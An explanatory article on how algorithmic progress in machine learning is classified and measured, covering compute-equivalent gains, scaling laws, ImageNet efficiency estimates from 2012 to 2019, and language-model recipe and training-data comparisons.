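# Types of algorithmic progress in machine learning: performance gains, new tasks and scaling enablement

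## Three ways a learning algorithm can improve

Algorithmic progress in machine learning is improvement in the methods that turn data and computation into a working system. It includes new neural network designs, better training procedures, and better ways of splitting a budget between model size and data. Many authors also include better data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence on advanced AI by an international group of experts, lists algorithms, compute and data as the three inputs to progress. It adds that algorithmic advances achieve more with the same computation and can also "enable qualitatively new capabilities".

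A better algorithm can help in three ways. It can improve performance on a task that earlier methods could already do (a performance gain). It can make it possible to do a task that earlier methods could not do at an affordable cost (a new-task gain). Or it can make additional computation improve performance where it previously helped little or not at all (scaling enablement). All three can be shown on a single graph of performance against computation.

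### Compute, loss and scaling laws

Training a neural network means repeatedly adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to improve its predictions on example data. Training compute is the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), or basic arithmetic steps, this takes. *GATE* (2025), a model of the economics of automation by the research organisation Epoch AI, puts the speed of one Nvidia H100, a chip built for AI work, at about 10^15 FLOP per second. At that rate, a run of 10^15 FLOP takes one second, a run of 10^20 takes a little over a day and a run of 10^25 takes about three hundred years, so developers spread large runs over thousands of chips.

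A language model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Its loss measures its prediction error on text held back from training. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the correct next token, averaged over many tokens, so a lower loss is better. A loss of 5.3 corresponds to a typical probability of 1 in 200 for the correct token, and a loss of 1.9 corresponds to about 1 in 7.

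No model reaches zero loss, because text is partly unpredictable. The irreducible loss is the part that no amount of compute removes, and the rest is the reducible loss. The irreducible loss depends on the data and should be the same for every model. Researchers estimate it indirectly, by fitting a curve to their results and seeing where it levels off. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) list estimates from several groups for several collections of text, ranging from 1.68 to 2.01. Their own estimate is 1.9.

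A scaling law is a fitted formula for how the loss, or another score, changes with compute, model size or data. The simplest form is a power law with a floor:

L(C) = E + a·C^(−α)

C is training compute, E is the irreducible loss, a is a constant that sets the height of the curve, and α is the exponent that sets how fast it falls. For small models of a current design, with 1.6 to 29 million parameters, Gundlach and colleagues fitted E = 1.9, a = 86.2 and α = 0.093. With that exponent, ten times the compute removes about 19 per cent of the reducible loss, and halving the reducible loss takes about 1,700 times the compute. In a 2022 study of much larger models, Hoffmann and colleagues used different text and a different tokenizer and found an exponent of 0.154, at which halving the reducible loss takes only about 90 times the compute.

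Their study also separated the two things that compute buys. With N for the number of parameters and D for the number of training tokens, the fit is

L(N, D) = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

and training takes roughly 6·N·D operations. For a developer who always picks the best combination of N and D, this collapses back into a single power law in C. All such formulas are empirical, and an exponent fitted at one scale may not hold at another.

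### The three kinds on one graph

A curve can show how a learning algorithm's performance changes with training compute. The horizontal axis is the logarithm of training compute, so each step to the right is a tenfold increase, and the vertical axis is performance, with better results higher up. The curve usually rises to the right.

In its pure form, a performance gain moves the whole curve sideways. If a new method needs one fifth of the compute at every level of performance, its curve lies 0.7 of a step (the logarithm of five) to the left of the old one, whatever the curve's shape. Read horizontally, the shift means the same result for less compute; read vertically, it means a better result for the same compute. Steven Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, quotes an illustration from Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic. In it, a twofold gain cuts the cost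 of scoring 40 per cent on a coding task from $10 million to $5 million, and the cost of scoring 60 per cent from $100 million to $50 million. The cost halves at both levels, so the curves are parallel.

Scaling enablement changes the curve's shape. The new curve may be steeper, so that each tenfold increase in compute improves performance more than before. The Transformer, the network design behind current language models, has this effect relative to the recurrent networks it replaced. In other cases, the old curve may have levelled off, or turned down because larger networks failed to train at all, and the new method keeps it rising. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, call an advance compute-dependent if it helps little or does harm at a baseline level of compute but helps a lot at a higher one, and compute-independent if it helps about equally at both.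 They treat the difference between low and high compute as a continuum, and Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* likewise describes compute-dependence as a matter of degree.

A method can also provide a new way to use compute, usually during inference, when the trained model is run. The system can then reason at length or produce many candidate answers and keep the best. A graph with only training compute on its horizontal axis omits inference compute, so it needs a second axis or a combined total. *GATE* uses a combined total and assumes, following earlier work by Villalobos and Atkinson, that a ten- to hundredfold increase in inference compute can replace about a tenfold increase in training compute. This substitution works only over a limited range.

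A new-task gain lets an algorithm learn a task that the old method either could not attempt or performed no better than guessing at any feasible budget. The new method's performance curve rises above the level of guessing within the feasible range.

No single paper appears to have introduced this three-way division, which organizes distinctions that several authors drew separately, mostly two at a time. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) is the closest early precursor. In it, Hernandez and Brown, then at OpenAI, measured how much less compute it took to repeat an old result, and argued that new capabilities were probably a larger part of progress than these savings. Sanderson and colleagues, and later Gundlach and colleagues, distinguished gains that stay the same at every scale from gains that change with scale.

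Advances can also be divided in other ways. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, distinguish advances that act like extra compute from those that act like extra data. Byrnes sorts advances by mechanism into five categories: changes to the core learning algorithm, techniques that let models handle long texts, optimisations for particular hardware, better data, and changes that he considers "not really quantifiable" as efficiency, such as training on human feedback. Categories based on mechanism need not match those based on effect, since better data could shift a curve, tilt it or start a new one.

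### The compute-equivalent gain

Researchers measure the distance between two curves with the compute-equivalent gain (CEG), which is how many times more compute the old method needs to match the new one at a stated level of performance. If the old method needs 10^20 FLOP to reach a given loss and the new one needs 2×10^19, the CEG is 5. The old method is called the reference algorithm, and a CEG is meaningful only if the reference algorithm is specified. Sanderson and colleagues credit the idea to Davidson and colleagues, who introduced it in 2023 to measure improvements made to a model after its main training.

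A single number is enough to describe the CEG only if the curves are parallel. Gundlach and colleagues therefore define the CEG as a function f(C), such that the new method with compute C/f(C) matches the old method with compute C. Most papers report the value at one chosen budget, f(C₀).

For two power laws the function has a simple form. Suppose that both methods face the same irreducible loss, that the old one has reducible loss a·C^(−α) and that the new one has b·C^(−β). Let C′ be the compute that the new method needs to match the old method at C. Then

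b·C′^(−β) = a·C^(−α)

and solving for C′ gives

C′ = (b/a)^(1/β) · C^(α/β)

Since f(C) is C divided by C′,

f(C) = (a/b)^(1/β) · C^(1 − α/β)

If α = β, the exponent on C is zero, so the gain is the same at every scale. This scale-invariant gain shifts the curve sideways. If β is larger than α, the new curve is steeper and the gain grows without limit as compute rises.

In an invented example with α = 0.08 and β = 0.10, the exponent on C is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2, so the gain grows tenfold for every 100,000-fold rise in compute. If the gain is 5 at 10^15 FLOP, it is 50 at 10^20. The table compares this steeper curve with a fivefold shift of the old one, with the constants set so that the old method's reducible loss is 3.00 at 10^15 FLOP.

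| Training compute (FLOP) | Reducible loss, old method | Reducible loss, shifted curve | Reducible loss, steeper curve | CEG, shifted curve | CEG, steeper curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^10 | 7.54 | 6.63 | 8.08 | 5 | 0.5 |
| 10^15 | 3.00 | 2.64 | 2.55 | 5 | 5 |
| 10^20 | 1.19 | 1.05 | 0.81 | 5 | 50 |
| 10^25 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.26 | 5 | 500 |

At 10^15 FLOP the two new methods perform almost equally well, so a researcher who tested them only there would have little reason to prefer one. At 10^10 FLOP the steeper method is worse than the one it will eventually replace, and the curves cross at about 3×10^11 FLOP. Sanderson and colleagues saw something like the lead-up to such a crossing when they trained small language models at two sizes. The methods they had classed as compute-dependent hurt the smaller models and roughly matched the baseline in the larger ones. *Notes on Implications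 of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026), from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, explains that one measurement at any scale is enough to determine a constant gain, if researchers somehow know that it is constant, while a scale-dependent gain has to be measured at many scales.

Extrapolations from small experiments are therefore sensitive to small errors in β. If the gain at 10^15 FLOP is still 5 but β is 0.105 instead of 0.10, the projected gain at 10^25 FLOP rises from 500 to about 1,200.

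The choice of performance target matters for the same reason. When the curves are not parallel, the gap between them is narrow at an easy target and wide at a hard one. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* reports that estimates of the pace of progress in image recognition vary by around a factor of ten depending on the difficulty of the target.

### Two directions of measurement

Anson Ho points out in *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* that the phrase "compute-equivalent" is ambiguous. A comparison of 2020 and 2024 algorithms could measure how much extra compute the 2020 algorithms would need to match what the 2024 algorithms achieve, or how much compute the 2024 algorithms save in matching what the 2020 algorithms achieved. Ho notes that these two quantities, which are often treated as the same, may differ, especially over long intervals, and that there is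 little reliable experimental evidence on this.

The two figures agree when the curves are parallel, but differ in the invented example. The new method needs 2×10^18 FLOP to match the loss the old method reaches with 10^20 FLOP, or one-fiftieth as much compute. The old method needs about 1.3×10^22 FLOP to match the loss the new method reaches with 10^20 FLOP, or 133 times as much. For two power laws, the second figure is the first raised to the power β/α, which here is 50^1.25.

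Which figure to use depends on the question. The saving measures how much less compute a newcomer would need to repeat an old result. The extra compute measures how much more yesterday's methods would need to match today's best system, and it is the larger figure when the new curve is steeper. The difference is extreme if the old method plateaus. The new method may then match the old one's best result with only a modest saving, while no amount of compute lets the old method match the new one.

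The ambiguity carries over to effective compute, which is physical training compute multiplied by the CEG of current methods over a reference algorithm. A post in Epoch AI's Gradient Updates newsletter explains that this measure is appealing because a better method has a similar effect to using more compute, so one number can represent both. Hernandez and Brown made an early estimate of growth in effective compute. Between 2012 and 2018, the compute used in the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold, and the compute needed to repeat a 2012 image recognition result fell 25-fold. They multiplied the two and got a 7.5-million-fold increase in effective compute.

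Hernandez and Brown, however, define effective compute as what it would have taken to scale up 2012 models to the capabilities of 2018. That is Ho's extra compute, while the factor of 25 is the compute saved in reaching an old result. They call this part of their paper speculative, and they thought 25 was probably too low for the frontier systems that interested them. Under their definition, the number would also be larger if the curves had become steeper in the meantime. In the invented example, a run of 10^20 FLOP with the new method is worth 1.3×10^22 FLOP of the old one, so multiplying by 50 would understate its effective compute.

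*GATE* uses effective compute as its central quantity, but acknowledges that this reduces algorithmic progress to a single dimension and does not capture how improvements vary with scale.

### When the gain has no finite value

A new-task gain often cannot be usefully measured by how much more compute the old method would need. If the old method's performance levels off below the required level, no amount of compute is enough. Gundlach and colleagues treat the CEG function as undefined at such points, and mention that the compute needed can informally be called "infinite". If the old method cannot produce the right kind of output, it has no performance curve to compare with. If its performance does keep rising, the test may need more compute than anyone could ever use, so the only available figure is an extrapolation.

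DQN, a method from 2013, learned to play simple video games by trial and error. Hernandez and Brown guess that scaling it up to match AlphaGo, the Go program that later beat leading professional players, "could easily have needed 1000x or more" compute, though nobody has tried. They add that, for early enough work, the alternative to a clever method is brute-force search through every possibility, which needs rapidly increasing compute as the problem grows. Measured against that baseline, the work that first made a capability possible is an astronomically large efficiency gain, much larger than any later saving on the same task. They doubt that such a number means much, and recommend looking at the whole graph instead.

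The argument is sound within limits, but it makes the size of a new-task gain depend almost entirely on which unworkable alternative one chooses as the baseline. Stating that a task was infeasible before a method and feasible after it is about as informative, and easier to check.

Whether a task is within reach depends partly on money. Suppose that in the invented example a task becomes feasible when the reducible loss falls to 0.3. The steeper method needs 2×10^24 FLOP to reach that loss. This is about sixty years of work for one H100 at full speed, or about a week for a cluster of a few thousand. The old method needs 3×10^27 FLOP, or about 100,000 chip-years. For a laboratory that can afford only the smaller run, the innovation has made a new task possible, while for one that could afford both, it has made an expensive task about 1,600 times cheaper.

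So one innovation can belong to several kinds. The steeper method lowers the loss at budgets that people already use, increases the gain from further compute, and makes the new task possible on a modest budget. An innovation's classification also depends on what the graph's vertical axis measures. Gundlach and colleagues note that instruction tuning, the later training that teaches a language model to follow requests, makes a model more useful without making its initial, general training more efficient. Instruction tuning therefore doesn't show up on a graph of the loss from that first stage, but it may raise the rate at which the model carries out requests correctly from near zero.

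## Image classification, 2012 to 2019

The first well-known measurement of a performance gain in deep learning was in image classification, the task of naming the main object in a photograph. For most of the 2010s the standard test was ImageNet, whose contest version has about 1.28 million labelled training images in 1,000 categories. AlexNet, a neural network with about 60 million parameters, won the 2012 contest with an error rate about 11 percentage points lower than the runner-up's. According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), the best reported error rate fell from 28.2 per cent in 2010 to 3.57 per cent in 2015.

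Hernandez and Brown found that the compute needed to train a network to AlexNet's accuracy fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019. They held accuracy fixed because researchers were also training with more compute, so error rates alone cannot show how much of the improvement came from better algorithms.

### Counting the compute

Hernandez and Brown set the target at 79.1 per cent top-5 accuracy, the level that their own copy of AlexNet reached. Top-5 accuracy is the share of test images for which the correct label is among the network's five highest-ranked predictions. They took open-source versions of later networks, trained most of them from scratch with little tuning, and counted the epochs (passes through the training images) each one took to match AlexNet. They then calculated the compute by multiplying the FLOP per training image, the images per epoch and the epochs needed to reach the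 target.

Training on an image costs about three times as much as classifying it, because working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as much computation as the prediction itself. AlexNet needs 0.77 billion operations to classify an image and trained for 90 epochs, so its total is

3 × (0.77 × 10^9) × (1.28 × 10^6) × 90 ≈ 2.7 × 10^17 FLOP

EfficientNet-b0, a 2019 network, needs 0.39 billion operations per image and reached the target in 4 epochs, for a total of 6.0 × 10^15 FLOP. The table shows every network that set a new record, with dates from a list that OpenAI published alongside the paper.

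| Network | Date | Epochs to target | Billion operations to classify an image | Training compute (FLOP) | Saving over AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | June 2012 | 90 | 0.77 | 2.7×10^17 | 1 |
| GoogLeNet | September 2014 | 8 | 2.00 | 6.1×10^16 | 4.3 |
| MobileNet v1 | April 2017 | 11 | 0.57 | 2.4×10^16 | 11 |
| ShuffleNet v1 | July 2017 | 24 | 0.14 | 1.3×10^16 | 21 |
| ShuffleNet v2 | June 2018 | 20 | 0.14 | 1.1×10^16 | 25 |
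| EfficientNet-b0 | May 2019 | 4 | 0.39 | 6.0×10^15 | 44 |

A 44-fold reduction in training compute over seven years is about five and a half halvings. Hernandez and Brown put the halving time at 16 months, though division gives a little over 15. Moore's law, with a doubling every two years, would have improved hardware 11-fold over the same period.

The saving in training compute has two parts, fewer epochs and less compute per epoch, and the record holders combined them differently. GoogLeNet runs filters of several sizes side by side on the same input (*Introduction to Computer Vision*, 2026). This took 2.6 times as much compute per image as AlexNet, but GoogLeNet needed only about one eleventh as many epochs. The ShuffleNets got most of their saving from using less than a fifth of AlexNet's compute per image. EfficientNet-b0 halved the compute per image and needed 22 times fewer epochs.

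The table omits two of the period's most influential designs, VGG-11 and ResNet-50. VGG-11, which replaced AlexNet's large filters with a deeper stack of small ones, reached 86.8 per cent top-5 accuracy but needed more compute than AlexNet to match AlexNet's accuracy. ResNet-50 reached 92.8 per cent, but it reduced the compute needed to match AlexNet by only a factor of 2.2, about half of GoogLeNet's earlier reduction. Comparing compute at AlexNet's accuracy understates the progress both designs made, because their main benefit was at accuracies that AlexNet never reached.

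Hernandez and Brown also tried a harder target, ResNet-50's accuracy of 92.9 per cent. EfficientNet-b1, which is slightly larger than EfficientNet-b0, reached it in 71 epochs with a tenth of the compute, and they reported a halving time of 17 months. They had worried that the rate would depend heavily on the target, so the similarity to the 16 months for the easier target surprised them. The check is only approximate, because a tenfold saving over the four years they state works out to a halving time of about 14 months, and the compute figures for the two networks on OpenAI's list imply a 23-fold saving.

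Counting operations separates algorithmic progress from cheaper or faster hardware. The research project Stanford DAWN tracked the dollar cost of training a network to about 93 per cent top-5 accuracy. The cost fell from $1,112.64 in October 2017 to $12.60 in September 2018, far faster than a halving every 16 months, because dollar costs also reflect newer chips, better use of them and lower cloud prices. Training time also depends on hardware. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) records a fall from 6.2 minutes to 47 seconds between 2018 and 2020 in a contest whose entrants were using more and more chips.

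### What produced the saving

Hernandez and Brown attribute the progress to five changes: sparsity (leaving out many of the connections between layers), batch normalisation (rescaling the signals inside the network during training), residual connections (shortcuts around layers), automated search for network designs, and choosing a network of the right size for the target. They ran only a few ablations and otherwise relied on the original papers' claims. They warned that the researchers who wrote them had an incentive to emphasise what was new.

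The gains from individual advances cannot simply be multiplied to give the total gain. Ioffe and Szegedy reported that batch normalisation cut the operations needed to reach an earlier network's accuracy by a factor of 14, and GoogLeNet brought a 4.3-fold saving. Together these two would give a 60-fold saving, which is more than the total. A technique's contribution also cannot always be measured by removing it from a network. When Hernandez and Brown removed batch normalisation from a ShuffleNet, they could not get it to learn at all, though they suspected that a more careful choice of starting parameters would have helped.

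Part of the saving came from using a smaller model. AlexNet was about the right size for the accuracy it reached, but ResNet-50 was too large for that target. Shrinking ResNet-50 by two steps of EfficientNet's scaling rule saved a factor of 2.1.

### How firm the 44 is

AlexNet reached 78.8 per cent accuracy after 62 epochs, and the remaining 28 added 0.3 percentage points. If training had stopped at 62 epochs, the measured saving would have been 30-fold.

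The learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters, mattered even more. The usual recipe cut it tenfold at fixed intervals, and many networks passed AlexNet's accuracy at epoch 31, just after the first cut. Hernandez and Brown replaced the sudden cuts with a smooth decline for every network except AlexNet. This often made the measured saving two to four times larger without meaningfully changing final accuracy. The exception for AlexNet skews the comparison less than it might seem, because its training is counted until it reaches its final accuracy, which the schedule should barely affect. Still, some of the saving credited to new networks in the table came from a better training schedule.

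One of EfficientNet's creators provided its figures after rerunning the training with a shorter warm-up, an opening phase at a low learning rate. The count included only four epochs, so a fifth epoch would have reduced the saving from 44-fold to 35-fold.

The halving time varies less than the total saving. A 30-fold saving over seven years gives a halving time of 17 months, and even an 11-fold saving, a quarter of the published figure, gives 24 months.

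Other choices made the estimate too low. The designers of the newer networks had tuned them for final accuracy, not for reaching AlexNet's level quickly, and the copy of AlexNet started from better initial parameters than the original. The estimate also omits AlexNet's own advance over earlier methods, which Hernandez and Brown thought was larger than the gains that followed. On the other hand, it covers only the final training run and leaves out the compute used to search for EfficientNet's design.

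### Estimating progress from published results

Erdil and Besiroglu retrained nothing. For *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* they collected 124 image classifiers from the original papers, estimated the training compute of each, and fitted a formula that predicts accuracy from compute, data and year of publication. Accuracy here is top-1, which counts only the network's single best guess. With their fitted values, the formula is

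P = σ(C) × σ(D)

C = 0.889 + 0.159·(year − 2012) + 0.154·ln(compute)

D = 1.783 + 0.019·(year − 2012) + 0.063·ln(images)

P is accuracy, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. Compute and images are measured as multiples of AlexNet's, so for AlexNet only the constants remain. The formula then predicts an accuracy of 0.71 × 0.86, or 61 per cent, compared with AlexNet's actual figure of about 63 per cent. Because the two factors multiply, a shortage of either compute or data limits accuracy.

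The formula uses the year of publication as a proxy for algorithmic quality. If a 2016 network does better than a 2012 network with the same compute and data, the difference counts as four years of algorithmic progress. Each year adds 0.159 to C, as much as multiplying compute by e^(0.159/0.154), or about 2.8, which implies that effective compute doubles about every eight months. When Erdil and Besiroglu repeated the fit on resampled data, they got an average of nine months, with a 95 per cent interval from about 4 to 25 months. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses the estimate to model whether AI research could accelerate itself.

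Erdil and Besiroglu used Shapley values, a method from game theory, to divide the credit for higher accuracy among algorithms, compute and data. The effect of each input depends on which others have already changed, so the Shapley value averages an input's effect over all possible orders of adding them. Suppose that better algorithms and more compute together raise accuracy from 60 to 80 per cent. Adding the compute first might raise accuracy by 8 points, leaving 12 for algorithms. Adding the algorithms first might raise it by 14 points, leaving 6 for compute. The averages are 13 points for algorithms and 7 for compute. With three inputs, there are six orders to average.

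By this method, algorithms account for 65 per cent of the improvement from AlexNet to ResNet-50 and compute for 35 per cent. From AlexNet to ViT-H/14, a much larger and later network, algorithms and compute account for 44 per cent each and data for 12 per cent. Algorithms therefore contributed more than compute in the early years and less in the later ones.

Most of the algorithmic gain came from saving compute rather than data. Between AlexNet and ResNet-50, compute-saving advances account for 59.7 per cent of the improvement and data-saving advances for 5.2 per cent. Hernandez and Brown found that much of the saving they measured came from training for fewer epochs, which they called data efficiency. In Erdil and Besiroglu's terms, this saves compute, because each epoch reuses the same images and training for fewer epochs requires less computation but just as large a dataset.

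Their formula treats all compute-saving progress as scale-invariant, though they cite evidence that this is too simple. In 2022 Andrej Karpathy rebuilt a 1989 network for reading handwritten digits and added modern techniques, which cut its error by more than half without extra compute or data. But a miniature vision transformer, a type of network that does very well at large scale, performed poorly when he tried it with the same compute as the 1989 network.

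### Easy and hard targets

The choice of accuracy target can greatly change the estimated rate of progress when an old method's error levels off as compute grows. In an invented example, a new method arrives four years after an old one. The old method's error, in per cent, is 16 + 32·C^(−1/3), and the new one's is 12 + 32·C^(−1/3), where C is compute in arbitrary units. The new method levels off at a lower error because it learns more from a limited set of images.

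| Target accuracy | Compute, old method | Compute, new method | Saving | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 68% | 8 | 4.1 | 2 | 50 months |
| 80% | 512 | 64 | 8 | 16 months |
| 83.5% | 262,144 | 360 | 729 | 5 months |
| 85% | out of reach | 1,214 | no finite value | none |

The same two methods give a halving time of 50 months at an easy target and 5 months at a hard one. At 83.5 per cent, the old method is within half a point of its limit, so each further improvement takes vast amounts of compute. The old method cannot reach targets above that limit, so there the newer method's advantage counts as a new-task gain instead of a performance gain.

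Erdil and Besiroglu estimate halving times for the compute needed on ImageNet of 7.7 months at 60 per cent accuracy, 6.7 at 80 per cent, 5.4 at 84 per cent and 0.7 at 88 per cent. Most of the drop comes between 84 and 88 per cent. In their formula, the amount of data limits accuracy. With ImageNet's 1.28 million images and 2012 methods, the limit is about 86 per cent, however much compute is available. The limit rises slightly each year, which greatly reduces the compute needed to reach targets near it. But the coefficient behind that rise, 0.019, is not statistically distinguishable from zero, and if it were zero, the halving time would be the same at every target the formula allows. The 0.7-month figure is therefore much less certain than the others.

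The choice of target also does not explain why Erdil and Besiroglu's estimate of nine months is so much shorter than Hernandez and Brown's 16. Erdil and Besiroglu's formula still gives less than eight months at AlexNet's accuracy. They suggest that the re-implemented networks also benefited from newer software libraries, but a faster library mainly shortens the time each operation takes, and Hernandez and Brown counted operations. The samples also differed, since Erdil and Besiroglu excluded networks found by automated search, which would rule out EfficientNet. The two estimates may not disagree, because the interval around Erdil and Besiroglu's estimate runs to 25 months.

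Actual training runs on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small images in ten categories, show how the accuracy target affects measured progress. *94% on CIFAR-10 in 3.29 Seconds on a Single GPU* (2024) reports using 3.6×10^14 FLOP to reach 94 per cent accuracy, 1.4×10^15 to reach 95 per cent and 7.2×10^15 to reach 96 per cent, so two more points required 20 times as much compute. Later versions in Keller Jordan's code repository, *cifar10-airbench*, cut the compute by a factor of 1.2 at 94 per cent and 2.3 at 96 per cent. Measured in halvings of compute, there was about four times as much progress at 96 per cent as at 94 per cent, although each target has its own program and the improvements were not identical.

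### Measurements after 2019

OpenAI said it would keep tracking efficiency records, but the ImageNet entries on its list end with EfficientNet in May 2019. Contests still use fixed targets. AlgoPerf, analysed in *Accelerating Neural Network Training* (2025), compares training algorithms by setting an error rate to reach within a time limit. On ImageNet, the target is 22.6 per cent for ResNet-50 and 22.7 per cent for a vision transformer. AlgoPerf holds the network fixed, which isolates the effect of the training method, whereas Hernandez and Brown's comparison mainly varied the network.

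On CIFAR-10, the *cifar10-airbench* program reaches 96 per cent accuracy with about a tenth of the compute that standard training uses for ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50. The record time for reaching 94 per cent on one Nvidia A100 chip fell from 3.29 seconds in 2024 to 1.98 seconds by 2026, according to *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming*. These times also depend on how well a program uses the chip.

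Newer designs have not always been better. *Do Newer Lightweight CNNs Perform Better Under Resource Constraints?* (Shahriar, 2026) compared nine small image classifiers from 2016 to 2024, adapting each to three datasets with the same procedure. EfficientNet-B0, the 2019 record holder, still offered one of the best trade-offs between accuracy and every resource measured, on all three datasets. A small MobileNet from 2024 used three times as many operations per image as its 2019 predecessor and was slightly less accurate. The study measured the resources needed to run the networks, mostly with a single training run for each, so its results cannot extend the 44-fold curve, but they suggest that progress in small image classifiers became less consistent after 2019.

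## Language-model recipes and training data, 2019 to 2025

ImageNet's training images stayed the same, so the compute savings in image classification came from better networks and training procedures. Developers of language models also changed their training text, which makes the sources of progress harder to separate. In an experiment published in September 2026, better text cut the compute needed for a given result 12-fold between 2019 and 2025, while better models and training procedures cut it 3.7-fold. The experiment used small models, and the balance may be different for commercial systems.

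### What changed in the recipe and in the text

A model's recipe specifies its design and training procedure. OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) and OLMo 2, a recent open model from the Allen Institute for AI, are both Transformers, but their recipes differ in many details.

One change is in how the network keeps track of word order. A Transformer compares each token with the tokens before it, but the comparison itself ignores their order. GPT-2 learned a list of numbers for every position in the text and added it to the numbers representing the token at that position. Newer recipes use rotary encoding, which rotates the lists being compared by an angle proportional to each token's position, so the result depends on how far apart the two tokens are.

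Developers simplified how networks normalise their internal signals. Layer normalisation subtracts the average of the signals and divides by their spread, while its successor, RMSNorm, only divides by their root mean square. Activation functions, which let a network represent more than straight-line relationships, became more elaborate. GPT-2's function, GeLU, transforms each number separately, whereas SwiGLU also multiplies each number by a second signal that can let it through or block it. Developers also improved the learning-rate schedule and the optimiser, which is the rule for adjusting the parameters after each batch of text.

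Preparing training data involves extracting text from web pages, removing duplicates and low-quality pages, and choosing a mixture from what remains. OpenWebText, from 2019, contains about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. UltraFineWeb, from 2025, draws on a scrape of the whole web. Its developers trained a classifier to predict which pages would improve a model and kept those.

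### Crossing seven recipes with seven collections of text

The 2026 experiment used one published recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, and the collections from OpenWebText to UltraFineWeb. The experimenters trained models at five compute budgets from 10^17 to 10^19 FLOP, varying the number of parameters at each to find the best split between model size and data. Every run used GPT-2's tokenizer and a context length of 2,048 tokens.

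They compared the models on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy tests, most of them multiple choice. They could not use loss, because it depends on the text. They measured each saving as a compute-equivalent gain, with the older version's score at a given budget as the target.

| Change from 2019 to 2025 | Saving per year (one standard deviation either way) | Total saving |
|---|---|---|
| Better recipe | 1.24 (1.19 to 1.29) | 3.7 |
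| Better text | 1.51 (1.45 to 1.57) | 12.0 |
| Both together | 1.57 (1.49 to 1.65) | about 15 |

The last total is the yearly rate compounded over six years. It is a third of the 44-fold saving that the separate gains would give if they multiplied.

The test scores looked more orderly. At 3.16×10^18 FLOP the experimenters trained all 49 combinations of recipe and text once each. The sum of one number for the recipe and one for the text accounted for 88 per cent of the variance in scores, so a good recipe helped about equally with old and new text. The remaining 12 per cent includes noise in the tests. The compute savings from recipe and text would multiply only if every combination also gained the same number of points from each doubling of compute. For a 44-fold saving, the newest combination would have to match a 10^19 FLOP model with about 2×10^17 FLOP, enough to train a model of roughly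 40 million parameters. Models that small may score close to chance on many of the questions, which would leave little room for further savings.

The experimenters thought the recipe figures were more uncertain than the ranges suggest, because they could tune only a few settings. They mainly tuned the learning rate, testing it at three model sizes and then setting it by formula. For OLMo 2, the newest recipe, they used the learning rates its developers had published for small models, which may have given it an advantage. In two anomalous results, the recipe for GPT-NeoX, an open model from 2022, did worse than GPT-2's at 10^19 FLOP but better at the smaller budgets, and the GPT-3 recipe was unstable on one of the collections.

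Other choices probably made the estimated recipe gain too low. Several newer techniques help mainly with large models or long texts, and some only make a finished model cheaper to run. The experimenters also argued that model research contributed mainly by making larger amounts of compute usable, a benefit that savings measured at a small, fixed budget cannot capture.

The gain from data depends heavily on the tests used to measure it. Models trained on the Pile, which includes scientific papers, computer code, legal opinions and patents, did much worse on OLMES than those trained on the older OpenWebText. OLMES consists largely of questions in ordinary English, so patents and code may have helped little, and a programming test could have reversed the order. The compute budgets were also too small for OpenWebText's limited size to matter. At the common rule of thumb of 20 tokens per parameter,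 a run of 10^19 FLOP uses about 6 billion tokens, fewer than OpenWebText contains. A run of 10^21 FLOP uses about 58 billion and would have to go through it six times.

### The parts of the recipe

Gundlach and colleagues measured the recipe's components separately. They started from a modern Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, replaced one component at a time with an alternative, adjusted the learning rate, and compared the compute needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

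| Choice of component | Compute saving |
|---|---|
| RMSNorm before each block of the network instead of after it | 1.87 |
| AdamW, the standard optimiser, instead of plain gradient descent | 1.67 |
| Rotary position encoding instead of a fixed pattern of waves | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU instead of GeLU | 1.17 |
| RMSNorm instead of layer normalisation, both before each block | 1.09 |
| Best learning-rate schedule instead of the worst | under 1.05 |

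None of the changes saved as much as a factor of two. The target loss was undemanding because every version had to be able to reach it. But when the team scaled up a modern Transformer and one with four components reverted to older versions, their scaling curves had almost the same slope. The fitted exponents, 0.093 and 0.089, imply that the modern version's advantage would only about double over a ten-million-fold increase in compute.

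The modern Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than an LSTM, the recurrent network that language models used before the Transformer. This combined gain was smaller than the 21.7-fold gain expected from multiplying the separate gains. Both figures include the switch from recurrent networks to Transformers, measured at about 10^15 FLOP, where its benefit was still modest.

That switch accounts for little of the shortfall. The four later changes were predicted to save a combined factor of 3.55 but saved only 1.33. Dividing these out of the predicted and measured totals leaves a factor of about 6 for the switch in both cases. The 1.33 is uncertain because it comes from curves fitted across many model sizes, while the separate gains come from individual training runs. When the combined comparison also uses individual runs, the four changes save a factor of 2.7, much closer to the prediction.

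### Why the gains do not multiply

Gundlach and colleagues compare their method to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The car might run worse than the original Model T because the rest of it was built for a different engine. Testing old parts one at a time in this way would exaggerate each new part's contribution.

Ablations that remove one change at a time can overstate or understate the combined gain from several changes. If two changes speed up training only when a network has both, training might take 1 unit of compute with both and 2 units with one or neither. Removing either change doubles the compute, so multiplying the separate gains gives a fourfold gain, although the true combined gain is twofold. If either change alone is enough, removing one has no effect as long as the other remains, so the ablations show no gain. Only a direct comparison of the complete old and new recipes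 gives the total gain.

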